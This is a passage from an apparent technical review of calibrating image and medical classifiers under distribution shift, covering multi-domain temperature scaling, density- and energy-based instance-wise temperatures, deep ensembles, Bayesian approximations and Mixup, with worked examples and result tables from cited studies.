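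A bachelor's thesis by Liu (2022), *Evaluating the Performance of the Model Selection with Average ECE*, partly replicates the simpler methods on simulated data from the linear-Gaussian model. Across 200 datasets, naive isotonic regression raised accuracy on unseen domains by 3.2 percentage points for logistic regression and 1.5 points for neural networks, but made no significant difference for decision trees, random forests or naive Bayes. The software Liu used can retrain a classifier on several splits of the data and average the results, so part of the gain may come from averaging. Each dataset had four spurious features and four training domains, fewer than the nine domains the theorem requires.

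Liu also trained hundreds of neural networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Average ECE across the training domains predicted accuracy on unseen domains better than validation accuracy did. For most classifiers, accuracy on unseen domains rose with the number of training domains.

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, measured calibration on unseen domains, but for variants of IRM and not for CLOvE. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 and most of its variants gave better calibration in the test domain than ordinary training did, and a stronger IRMv1 penalty improved it further. The results were less consistent on three datasets where the domains differ in appearance: rotated digits, PACS with paintings held out, and VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs. The table shows the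 variance of ECE across domains, in squared percentage points.

| Method | Rotated digits | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| IRMv1 | 3.6 | 23.6 | 66.0 |
| IRM with information bottleneck | 0.2 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| PAIR | 11.2 | 6.2 | 33.5 |

The information bottleneck variant penalizes variance in the network's features, which discourages the network from keeping unnecessary detail. PAIR balances ordinary training against two invariance penalties. IRMv1 was less consistent than ordinary training on all three datasets, and no variant was more consistent on all three. For ordinary training on PACS, the variance used to measure consistency had a spread of 17.4 over three runs, so differences on that dataset mean little.

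The variance can also be low when a model is poorly calibrated in every domain, or when it is overconfident in one domain and equally underconfident in another. Yoshida and Naganuma argue that this is rare, since models with similar ECE across domains usually had low ECE in their experiments. They chose when to stop training so that the methods had similar accuracy on the unseen domain, which makes the calibration comparison fairer but requires test labels.

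### Small samples, constant predictions and unequal prevalence

With finite data, a stable feature can look unstable. In the first Colored MNIST example, the digit-only classifier has a true ECE of zero. With 100 labelled images from a domain, its measured ECE would average about 0.035 from sampling noise alone, close to the colour-based classifier's true 0.043. With 10,000 images, that average would fall to about 0.003, and the two classifiers would be easy to tell apart.

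Enforcing invariance too strictly on noisy data can leave only a constant prediction. Kamath and colleagues imitated sampling noise by slightly changing the parameters of three training domains, for example from 25% label noise to 24.5% in one and 25.5% in another. Before the change, the exact version of the IRMv1 constraint yielded a classifier that used the digit. Afterwards, it yielded only the classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half. A constant prediction that matches the class proportions is also perfectly calibrated in every domain that shares them, so a strong calibration penalty on a few small domains carries the same risk.

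Hospitals with different proportions of sick patients cause a more basic problem. In the earlier label-shift example, a score of 0.8 was correct at a hospital where half of the patients were sick, but should have been 0.31 at one where 10% were. The test result is equally informative about the disease at both hospitals, yet a classifier that uses it isn't calibrated across domains. The linear-Gaussian theorem avoids this problem by assuming equal class proportions. If the proportions differ, no linear classifier of that kind can be calibrated in every domain, because each domain needs a different constant term.

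Reweighting the training domains to the same class proportions before measuring calibration would remove this difference. The label-shift correction could then adjust the probabilities to the local prevalence at a new hospital, but estimating that prevalence requires unlabeled patient data from the hospital. Another option is to learn from the training domains how to predict a temperature for each new domain, instead of using a single set of probabilities for all domains.

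## Post-hoc calibrators built for shifts they have not seen

When no target data exist yet, the simplest option is to keep the temperature fitted on the source data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that ordinary post-hoc methods clearly improved the calibration of recent image networks on clean and mildly corrupted photographs. The benefit shrank quickly as the corruption grew, and the methods sometimes made calibration worse.

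*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) found a similar gap for new subtypes of familiar classes, such as a dog breed missing from the training data. On one dataset, a temperature fitted on the seen subtypes gave an ECE of 1.4% on those subtypes and 17.8% on unseen ones, down from 21.7% before scaling. A temperature fitted on the unseen subtypes closed most of the gap, but using it requires first identifying which inputs belong to unseen subtypes.

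### One temperature or one per input

A single temperature cannot calibrate two groups that have the same confidence but different accuracy. Suppose a classifier reports 0.88 for equal numbers of sharp and blurry X-rays, and is right about 88% of the sharp ones and 73% of the blurry ones. The best single temperature, 1.4, turns every 0.88 into 0.81, which is too low for the sharp images and too high for the blurry ones. Using a temperature of 1 for sharp images and 2 for blurry ones calibrates both groups, whatever the proportion of each.

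The difficulty is telling which images need the higher temperature. If nearly all the training images were sharp, one possible rule is to use a temperature of 2 for any image that looks unlike them. The two additional groups in the table show where this rule fails.

| Images reported at 0.88 | Like the training images? | Accuracy | Single temperature | Familiarity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | yes | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
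| Blurry | no | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Sharp, with an unfamiliar border | no | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Sharp, but a new virus mimics the disease | yes | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The rule does worse than the single temperature when an image is unfamiliar in a way that doesn't affect the classifier, or when a familiar-looking image has a new meaning. In Penso and Goldberger's test on artworks and clip art, described earlier, the link between resemblance and accuracy was weak.

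### Learning temperatures from several domains

Gong and colleagues use labelled images from several calibration domains, which are separate from the domain that trained the classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on the calibration images and take the features from its second-to-last layer.
2. Sort these features into clusters with k-means, which groups points around a chosen number of centres.
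3. Fit a temperature to the labelled images in each cluster.
4. Give each new image the temperature of the cluster whose centre is nearest.

A variant fits a linear regression from the clusters' average features to their temperatures, so it can predict temperatures between and beyond the clusters. Both versions assume that a target image needs about the same correction as the calibration images nearest to it. This requires that the calibration domains together cover the target's inputs, and that the classifier is as accurate on target images as on similar calibration images.

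The test domains were truly held out, since Gong and colleagues used them neither to train the network nor to fit temperatures. They tried all 12 ways of dividing Office-Home into one training domain, two calibration domains and one target, and all 60 ways of dividing DomainNet into two, three and one. These are the average ECEs:

| Method | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 8.7% | 17.0% |
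| Temperature from the training domain | 10.5% | 16.9% |
| One temperature from all calibration domains | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| Temperature of the nearest cluster | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Temperature from regression | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| Temperature from target labels | 3.9% | 2.0% |

Most of the gain came from having labels from more domains. Clustering added 1.4 percentage points on DomainNet and nothing on Office-Home, and regression was worse than a single pooled temperature on DomainNet.

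Pooling can also make calibration worse. For a network trained on product pictures and tested on ordinary photographs, the ECE was 4.6% without recalibration, 10.8% with the pooled temperature and 8.7% with clusters. The calibration domains were artworks and clip art, which the networks generally classified less accurately than photographs, so the fitted temperatures were probably too high. Gong and colleagues observe that calibration was best for targets of intermediate realism, such as sketches in DomainNet. These targets have both more and less realistic calibration domains, whereas photographs and crude drawings are at the ends of the range.

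Gong and colleagues report an ECE almost 9 points lower than TransCal's on Office-Home. However, they took TransCal's figures from its original paper, which used differently trained networks, and their method had labels from two extra domains. Those labels might be more useful for training. When they trained and calibrated a network on all three non-target domains, its ECE was about 7%, the same as with clusters, but its accuracy was 63% instead of 52%. Clustering therefore makes most sense when the classifier is already fixed.

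Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, keep the domains separate instead of looking for clusters. They fit a temperature $T_k$ on the labelled images of each calibration domain $k$. They then label every image in that domain with $T_k$ and fit a linear regression that predicts this number from the image's features $\psi(x)$:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{k}\sum_{i\in k}\bigl(\theta\cdot\psi(x_i)-T_k\bigr)^2$$

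A new image gets the temperature $\hat\theta\cdot\psi(x)$, without anyone having to say which domain it comes from.

Every image in a domain has the same $T_k$, so the regression learns what distinguishes the domains and not directly what makes an image hard. If every calibration hospital had equal numbers of sharp and blurry X-rays, each would have a temperature of 1.4, and the regression would predict 1.4 for every image, although clustering could separate the two kinds. If some hospitals instead had mostly sharp images and others mostly blurry ones, the regression could learn to raise the temperature for blur.

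The table gives the ECE of one network design, ResNet-50, averaged over domains that Yu and colleagues did not use to fit the temperatures. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells from different laboratory experiments. GLDv2 contains photographs of landmarks, and each client in a decentralised training system is treated as a domain. ImageNet-C contains corrupted versions of ImageNet images.

| Dataset | No recalibration | One pooled temperature | Predicted temperatures |
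|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | 26.2% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| GLDv2 | 11.4% | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 6.9% | 5.7% | 4.6% |

The RxRx1 result is the most impressive, because the method used 4 experiments for calibration and 14 new ones for testing. The ImageNet-C test is easier than it sounds, because the calibration domains were clean images and the mildest and most severe versions of each corruption, and the test domains were intermediate versions of the same corruptions.

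Predicted temperatures gave lower ECE than the pooled temperature on more than half of the test domains in each dataset, and slightly higher ECE on the rest. The gains were largest on domains where the pooled temperature did badly. Afrin and Shihab, by contrast, give priority to the Brier score and NLL when comparing recalibration methods.

Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far a learned calibration map can be from the best one on a new domain. The bound is small if the map is accurate on every calibration domain, the new domain's inputs resemble some mixture of the calibration domains' inputs, and the best single map for both that mixture and the new domain has low error. That last error can't be measured without target labels, so the bound still relies on the assumption that one correction suits both old and new domains.

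### Fitting on distorted images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, need only one labelled source, because they create the other domains by adding noise:

1. Measure the network's accuracy on held-out source images, and choose ten evenly spaced accuracy levels from there down to random guessing.
2. For each level, find the amount of Gaussian pixel noise that lowers the accuracy to that level.
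3. Combine the ten noisy copies of the images, keeping their original labels.
4. Fit temperature scaling, isotonic regression or another calibrator to the combined set.

This method assumes that noise changes the relation between confidence and accuracy in about the same way as the real shift does. At the noisier blood-test laboratory, where the variance of the values doubled, adding noise of variance 1 to the source values would reproduce the target exactly and give the correct temperature of 2. When the amount of noise is unknown, fitting to ten amounts gives a temperature that is a compromise between them. For the laboratory with more precise equipment, the method would move the temperature in the wrong direction.

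Tomani and colleagues tested on distortions that they had not used for fitting: rotations, shifts, shears and zooms of CIFAR-10 images, and blur, weather effects and other corruptions of ImageNet. The corruptions included shot and speckle noise, which are fairly similar to Gaussian noise, but rotation is very different. Averaging their results over networks gives these ECEs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 4 networks | ImageNet, 7 networks |
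|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 22.3% | 11.3% |
| Source temperature | 15.9% | 7.5% |
| Temperature from noisy images | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Isotonic regression, source images | 17.5% | 13.9% |
| Isotonic regression, noisy images | 7.7% | 4.9% |

Fitting on noisy images helped isotonic regression on all 11 networks but temperature scaling on only nine. For VGG19 on ImageNet, it raised the ECE of temperature scaling from 4.5% to 9.3%, which is worse than the 5.7% without recalibration. The gains for isotonic regression also depend on the measure. On all seven ImageNet networks, isotonic regression fitted on noisy images had a worse NLL than temperature scaling fitted on ordinary source images.

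The evaluation favours the method in one respect, because Tomani and colleagues pooled ten strengths of each distortion, starting from none, before computing the ECE. A single temperature that is too high for mild distortions and too low for severe ones can get a low ECE on such a pool, because the errors partly cancel. When they looked at each strength separately, temperatures fitted on noisy images left the network about as badly calibrated on clean images as it was originally. Isotonic regression did not have this problem. Tomani and colleagues suggest that one number is too inflexible to suit the whole range from clean images to unrecognisable ones.

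The method also improved every calibrator tested on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The test covered only one network, but it is better evidence than results on more synthetic distortions would be, because ObjectNet's photographs are not edited ImageNet images.

### Distance from the training data

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, criticise both approaches for relying on shifts that someone has to anticipate. Their density-aware calibration uses only the training images and an ordinary held-out source set. It works like this:

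1. Store the features that several layers of the network compute for the training images.
2. For a new image, measure the distance $s_l(x)$ in each layer $l$ to its $k$-th nearest training image, where $k$ is between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset.
3. Divide the image's logits by
$$S(x)=w_0+\sum_l w_l\,s_l(x),\qquad w_l\ge0$$
4. Pass the result to another calibrator, such as temperature scaling.

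The weights $w_l$ minimize the squared error on the held-out source images. With one layer, $w_0=0.25$, and $w_1=2.5$, an image at distance 0.3 gets a temperature of 1, and one at distance 0.7 gets a temperature of 2.

The method relies on extrapolation, although Tomani and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions about the shifted data. In the one-layer example, an image at distance 1.1 gets a temperature of 3, even if no held-out source image was that far away. Because $w_l\ge0$, a greater distance can also never raise the confidence. The classifier would therefore become underconfident on the X-rays with an unfamiliar border if the border increased their distance in a layer with a positive weight.

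Tomani and colleagues fitted the method without corrupted images, so the corruption benchmarks were a held-out test. They compared it with a single temperature fitted on source data, using 12 networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. They averaged the ECE over corruption types and severities, including clean images, which avoids the cancellation in the earlier evaluation. Adding distances before temperature scaling lowered this average for all 12 networks, and the mean across networks fell from 7.3% to 6.1%. The Brier score improved for nine networks and stayed the same for three.

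The gains were uneven. The ECE of one CIFAR-100 network fell from 11.5% to 6.5%, while that of two other networks fell by less than 0.05 percentage points. For a vision transformer, which was already well calibrated, the source temperature raised the ECE from 3.8% to 4.2%, and using distances only brought it back to 3.8%.

The logits were never among the layers with the largest weights. This suggests that earlier layers contain information about errors that a calibrator loses if it uses only the network's output. However, users need access to those layers and a stored set of training features.

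### Energy scores and unrelated images

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, stay with the logits but use a quantity that softmax discards. The energy of an input is

$$F(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but their energies are $-2.4$ and $-12.4$. Lower energy means larger logits overall, which tend to occur on familiar inputs and correct predictions.

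Kim and Kwon fit one Gaussian curve to the energies of correctly classified source images, and another to those of misclassified images and semantic out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the classes. Writing $P_c$ and $P_w$ for the two curves, the temperature for an input is

$$T(x)=T_0-\theta_1P_c(F(x))+\theta_2P_w(F(x))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary source temperature. They choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ by minimising squared error on the source images and the unrelated ones together. An energy typical of correct predictions lowers the temperature, and one typical of errors raises it.

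The method assumes that energy separates right from wrong predictions on the target in much the same way as on these images. Oddly, an input whose energy is far from both curves gets the source temperature $T_0$, however strange the input is, because both densities are close to zero there.

For CIFAR-10, Kim and Kwon fitted the energy method on 5,000 source images and 100 photographs of house numbers, then tested it on corrupted images not used for fitting. For one type of network, the ECE averaged over severities, including clean images, was 12.9% without recalibration, 9.3% with a source temperature and 4.5% with the energy method. The gain was much smaller for the same type of network on ImageNet, where the figures were 7.0%, 5.5% and 4.9%. On corrupted ImageNet images, the energy method and the best version of density-aware calibration almost tied, at 5.0% and 5.1%. Combining energy with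 distances gave 5.7%.

These comparisons don't show whether the energy score or the unrelated images explain the difference in results, since the competing methods saw only source images. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this by giving the same unrelated images to ordinary calibrators. They labelled each unrelated image with a probability of $1/K$ for every class, added these images to the labelled source set, and fitted a temperature as usual. With this change, temperature scaling was at least as good as the energy method on their eight natural-shift tasks.

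To see the effect of the unrelated images, suppose that every held-out source prediction in a two-class problem has a logit difference of 2 and 88% are right, so the best temperature is 1. Now add one unrelated image for every ten source images, with a label of 0.5 for each class.

| Logit difference on unrelated images | Fitted temperature | New confidence on source images |
|---|---|---|
| no unrelated images | 1 | 0.88 |
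| 2 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

The more confident the network is about images it cannot classify, the higher the fitted temperature. A temperature that lowers confidence from 0.88 to 0.79 helps at the noisier blood-test laboratory, where 73% of such predictions are right, though 0.79 is still too high. On the source, 0.79 is 9 points too low. At the laboratory with more precise equipment, where 98% are right, it is 19 points too low, compared with 10 before.

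Exposure to unrelated images thus lowers confidence on all images, and a single temperature fitted this way adjusts shifted and source images alike. This helps when the shift makes the network overconfident by about as much as the exposure lowers its confidence. The size of that reduction depends on the number of unrelated images, and the right number cannot be determined from source data alone. Kim and Kwon used between 2% and 28% as many unrelated images as source images, depending on the dataset. Roschewitz and colleagues used about 10% for every task, but they chose this share after comparing results on both source and shifted test sets, so the shifted data had some influence on the choice.

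### Temperatures from margins and ranks

Two newer methods also set a temperature for each input but need neither hidden layers nor unrelated images. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) computes the temperature from the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. It reports lower calibration error than global and class-wise scaling on corrupted ImageNet images, sketches, and data with very unequal class sizes.

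*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets each prediction's temperature according to its confidence rank. The temperature is a linear function of $1-q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the share of predictions with lower confidence, so the least and most confident predictions can get different corrections. According to the paper, this makes the correction more stable when a shift rescales all the logits but roughly preserves their order.

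A stable correction is useful only if it is still right after the shift. A shift can lower the accuracy at every rank without changing the ranking, and then the temperatures need to change.

Both methods also use less information than distances or energies provide. In a two-class problem, predictions with equal confidence also have equal margins and ranks, so the sharp and blurry X-rays reported at 0.88 would get the same temperature. With two classes, these methods can change how reported confidence maps to corrected confidence, as isotonic regression does, but they cannot separate inputs that have the same confidence and different accuracy. With more classes, the margin adds some information, because two images with the same confidence can have different runner-up probabilities.

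## Corruption benchmarks: ensembles and Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks that share a design but are trained from different random starting weights. A single network may give 0.88 confidence for both a sharp X-ray and a blurry one. Separately trained networks may agree on the sharp image but disagree on the blurry one, in which case averaging lowers the confidence only for the blurry image. The method requires no target data and no assumptions about the shift. It is usually tested on a corruption benchmark, made by degrading ordinary test images with noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions at graded severity.

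### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three networks give pneumonia a probability of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Each is 95% confident in its own answer, but their average is only 0.65. For $M$ networks, with $\hat p^{(m)}_k$ the probability that network $m$ gives to class $k$,

$$\max_k\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat p^{(m)}_k\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\max_k\hat p^{(m)}_k$$

The left-hand side is the ensemble's confidence and the right-hand side is the average confidence of its members, so an ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. It is less confident only when they favour different classes. For example, if three members assign pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, they all favour the same class, and the ensemble's confidence equals their average confidence of 0.85.

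Averaging does not correct errors that all the members share. If a new virus mimics bacterial pneumonia, all three networks may give the wrong disease a probability of 0.95, and then the ensemble will too. At the noisier blood-test laboratory, every network that has learned the source formula reports 0.88 for a patient with $x=1$, so an ensemble of any size also reports 0.88, although the correct probability is 0.73. Members disagree when the training data don't determine the answer, but a shift can also lower accuracy on inputs where the data seemed to determine it.

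### Bayesian averages and their approximations

Bayesian neural networks average over every plausible setting of the weights $w$. They start from a prior distribution over the weights and use the training data $\mathcal D$ to turn it into a posterior distribution $p(w\mid\mathcal D)$. The prediction is

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\,dw$$

Ordinary training keeps a single setting, roughly the one with the highest posterior density. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a realistic network, so researchers approximate it:

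- Monte Carlo dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units each time it makes a prediction, and averages the results of many such runs.
- Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts its means and variances during training to bring it close to the posterior.
- The Laplace approximation trains a network normally, then places a Gaussian around the final weights. The Gaussian is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the loss.
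- SWAG also uses a Gaussian, fitted to weights saved at intervals during training.
- Last-layer methods apply one of these ideas to the final layer only.

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) treats a deep ensemble as another approximation of the posterior, made up of single points at several of its peaks. The other methods usually describe the region around one peak.

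With ten samples, dropout and variational inference need ten runs of the network for each prediction. A ten-member ensemble also needs ten runs, plus ten times the storage. Last-layer methods need little more computation or storage than a single network because all the samples share the same features. But if a corruption distorts those features, every sample is computed from the same distorted values.

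### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues ran the original comparison of these methods under shift. In the image experiments, they trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set (16 types of corruption at five severities). Each ensemble had ten members. The table gives the median and upper quartile of ECE across the corrupted sets.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
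|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Source temperature | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Variational inference | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 13.6% | 29.2% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Last-layer variational inference | 13.5% | 27.5% | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On a typical CIFAR-10 corruption, temperature scaling fitted on clean images had an ECE almost as low as an ensemble's. The gap widened on harder corruptions, and on ImageNet the ensemble's ECE was less than half that of temperature scaling in both cases. Ensembles also had the best median Brier scores, at 0.299 on CIFAR-10 (against 0.392 for temperature scaling) and 0.667 on ImageNet (against 0.726). Dropout's low ECE on ImageNet is less impressive because its Brier score of 0.754 was worse than the single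 network's 0.733. Last-layer methods mostly did not improve on a single network, although last-layer dropout lowered ECE on ImageNet.

To test whether ensembles do better because they have more weights in total than a single network, Ovadia and colleagues trained networks with twice as many filters. These were no better calibrated under medium or severe corruption. Larger ensembles, with up to 50 members, kept improving the results, but five members gave most of the gain.

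Ensembles did not improve calibration on every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift in an ad-click prediction task by replacing categorical values with random ones. The median ECE was 9.7% for a single network, 11.3% after temperature scaling, 10.0% for an ensemble and 8.5% for dropout. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score, 0.366 against 0.385 for the single network, so its predictions were more informative even though they were not better calibrated.

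The performance of variational inference varied most between tasks. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, it had the best Brier score of all the methods under strong shift, despite having the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits. On the advertisements, it trained so poorly that its ECE was 25.4%. Rankings on small digit datasets therefore do not reliably predict rankings on larger problems.

### More exact Bayesian averaging can do worse

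Averaging over the full posterior can make a classifier less accurate under shift than ordinary training does, even if averaging over a few networks helps. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) approximated the full average with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that comes much closer to the exact posterior. On clean CIFAR-10 images, this average was over five percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained network. On the most heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

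They trace the problem to weights that the training data do not constrain. In MNIST, pixels near the edge of the image are black (zero) in every training example. The weight $w_k$ on such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so its posterior is the same as its prior, for example a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$. Ordinary training penalises large weights, so it drives $w_k$ to zero instead.

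The difference has no effect until those pixels are nonzero. Suppose noise gives 100 of them a value of 1. They have no effect on the ordinary network. In each network sampled from the posterior, they add a random amount with standard deviation $\alpha\sqrt{100}$ to every neuron in the first layer. With $\alpha=0.1$, the value in the MNIST experiments, the standard deviation is 1, and the sampled networks' classifications depend partly on these random amounts.

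Black pixels are a special case. The same thing happens whenever some weighted sum of the inputs is constant throughout the training data:

$$\sum_j c_j x_j=c_0\quad\text{for every training input}$$

If two neighbouring pixels are always equal, for instance, the training data don't determine how the network should react to a difference between them. In convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to small patches across the image, the regularity must hold across those patches. Noise easily breaks such regularities, while rotating or moving the image tends to preserve them. Consistent with this, Bayesian networks did worst on noise and comparatively well on rotated and moved digits.

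Izmailov and colleagues tested the explanation by adding noise to MNIST images. Noise along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected the ordinary network, while the two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinarily trained network, which is insensitive to noise in the low-variance directions.

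Accuracy suffered more than calibration. On average across the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the Bayesian average had better ECE and log-likelihood than a single network, presumably because the random contributions make the sampled networks disagree, so confidence falls along with accuracy. But it was worse than a single network on severe impulse noise and pixelation, and much worse than a deep ensemble under severe corruption in general.

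*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) found that deep ensembles and variational inference were better calibrated than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo even on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images. Seligmann and colleagues later found that, on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the predictions of dropout and SWAG were closer to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than a deep ensemble's were. Ensembles therefore can't owe their good calibration to approximating the posterior especially well.

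A different prior removes much of the problem. Izmailov and colleagues give the first-layer weights the prior

$$p(w)=\mathcal N(0,\;\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\epsilon$ is a small positive number and $\alpha$ here sets the overall scale. In a direction where the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, which keeps the weights close to zero. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this was the only Bayesian version that consistently matched deep ensembles on ECE and log-likelihood. It was still less accurate than a single network when the corruption changed the contrast. The experiments used small networks, because even these took hours on eight processors, so they leave open how well the prior would work in a large one.

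The prior also doesn't help with spurious features. In one experiment, ten pixels revealed the class of every training digit but not of the test digits. A convolutional network was 49% accurate on the test digits, a deep ensemble 73%, and a Bayesian average 64% with either prior. The spurious pixels vary a lot in the training data, so the new prior allows them large weights.

### Calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

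Averaging lowers confidence whether or not it was too high. Suppose half of the patients are sick, and two tests are each right 80% of the time, independently of each other given the patient's condition. Two classifiers each use a different test. Both report 0.8 for the predicted class and are perfectly calibrated. They agree on 68% of patients, and when they agree they are right $0.64/(0.64+0.04)=94\%$ of the time, but their average is still 0.8. When they disagree, the average is 0.5, which is correct. The ensemble is therefore underconfident, with an ECE of about 0.10.

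Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, prove that this is general for two classes. They define

$$D(p)=\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-p(X))^2-p(X)(1-p(X))\bigr]$$

where $Y$ is 1 or 0 and $p(X)$ is the reported probability that it is 1. $D$ is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive when overconfidence dominates and negative when underconfidence does. For the average $\bar p$ of $M$ classifiers,

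$$D(\bar p)=\frac1M\sum_{m}D(p_m)-\frac1{M^2}\sum_{m,n}\mathbb E\bigl[(p_m(X)-p_n(X))^2\bigr]$$

The last term is positive unless all the classifiers are identical, so an average of calibrated classifiers that differ is underconfident. In the example with two tests, $D(\bar p)$ is $-0.058$.

Their results on unshifted CIFAR-100 images show the size of the effect:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
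| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Ensemble | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble of these | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Ensemble with one temperature fitted after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

Calibrating the members before averaging them more than doubled the ensemble's calibration error. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points but could not raise average confidence, so an ensemble of calibrated members was bound to be underconfident. When the members are overconfident, averaging brings confidence closer to accuracy, which explains why early studies found that it improved calibration.

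Rahaman and Thiery recommend averaging the members' predictions first and then fitting one temperature to the result. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) describes dividing every member's logits by a shared temperature before averaging. That temperature is chosen to suit the average, which leaves the individual members slightly overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery found that the two approaches performed about equally well, but only a temperature applied after averaging is sure to leave the predicted class unchanged.

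They also tested their approach under corruption, with 30 networks trained on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On images with added Gaussian noise, the ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble with a temperature fitted on clean images. The temperature also lowered the ensemble's NLL from 1.145 to 1.059. In all of their experiments the fitted temperature was below 1, so it raised confidence, which helped here because the ensemble was still underconfident on the noisy images. However, under a shift severe enough to make the ensemble overconfident, the same temperature would increase the calibration error.

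### Ensembles of networks trained on blended images

The networks in that test were trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images much as PseudoCal blends target images, but also blends their labels. A 70–30 blend gets a label of 0.7 for one class and 0.3 for the other, so the network learns to make less confident predictions. Averaging predictions then lowers the confidence further.

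Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, measured the combined effect on clean and corrupted images. These are their ECEs for deep ensembles of four networks, with the corrupted results averaged over 15 types of corruption at five severities:

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
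|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.8% | 9.8% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 6.2% | 8.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Class-adjusted Mixup | 1.9% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 0.6% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

Mixup made the ensembles underconfident on clean images, which partly offset their overconfidence on corrupted ones. Calibrating on clean images would remove this offset. Mixup more than quadrupled the ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images, so evaluating only on corrupted images would show its benefit but miss this harm.

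Wen and colleagues proposed class-adjusted Mixup as a remedy. After each pass through the training data, the method compares accuracy with confidence for each class on held-out images, then applies Mixup only to classes where the network is overconfident. It applied Mixup to cats and dogs in most passes but to cars and ships in few. The method worked better with BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that needs less memory and computation because its members share most of their weights. In that setting, it lowered calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 6.4% with ordinary Mixup to 1.2%, while the error on corrupted images barely changed, from 9.3% to 9.7%. Adding temperature scaling improved calibration further on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

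AugMix combines several distorted copies of one image and keeps the original label, so it trains the network to tolerate distortion without training it to be less confident. It gave the deep ensembles their lowest ECE on both corrupted sets, although their ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images was still higher than with standard training. Label smoothing, which moves some of each label's probability to the other classes, caused the same problem with ensembles as Mixup did. Wen and colleagues conclude that softened labels cause the problem, rather than augmentation itself.

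Rahaman and Thiery found that averaging also worsened the calibration of Bayesian methods for networks trained with Mixup on CIFAR-100, raising the ECE from 3.3% to 5.5% for SWAG and from 4.9% to 9.1% for dropout. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) instead makes the ensemble members differ by giving each its own kind of augmentation, along with some unaltered images, and reports better calibration on both ordinary and shifted data.

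### Pretrained networks that start from the same weights

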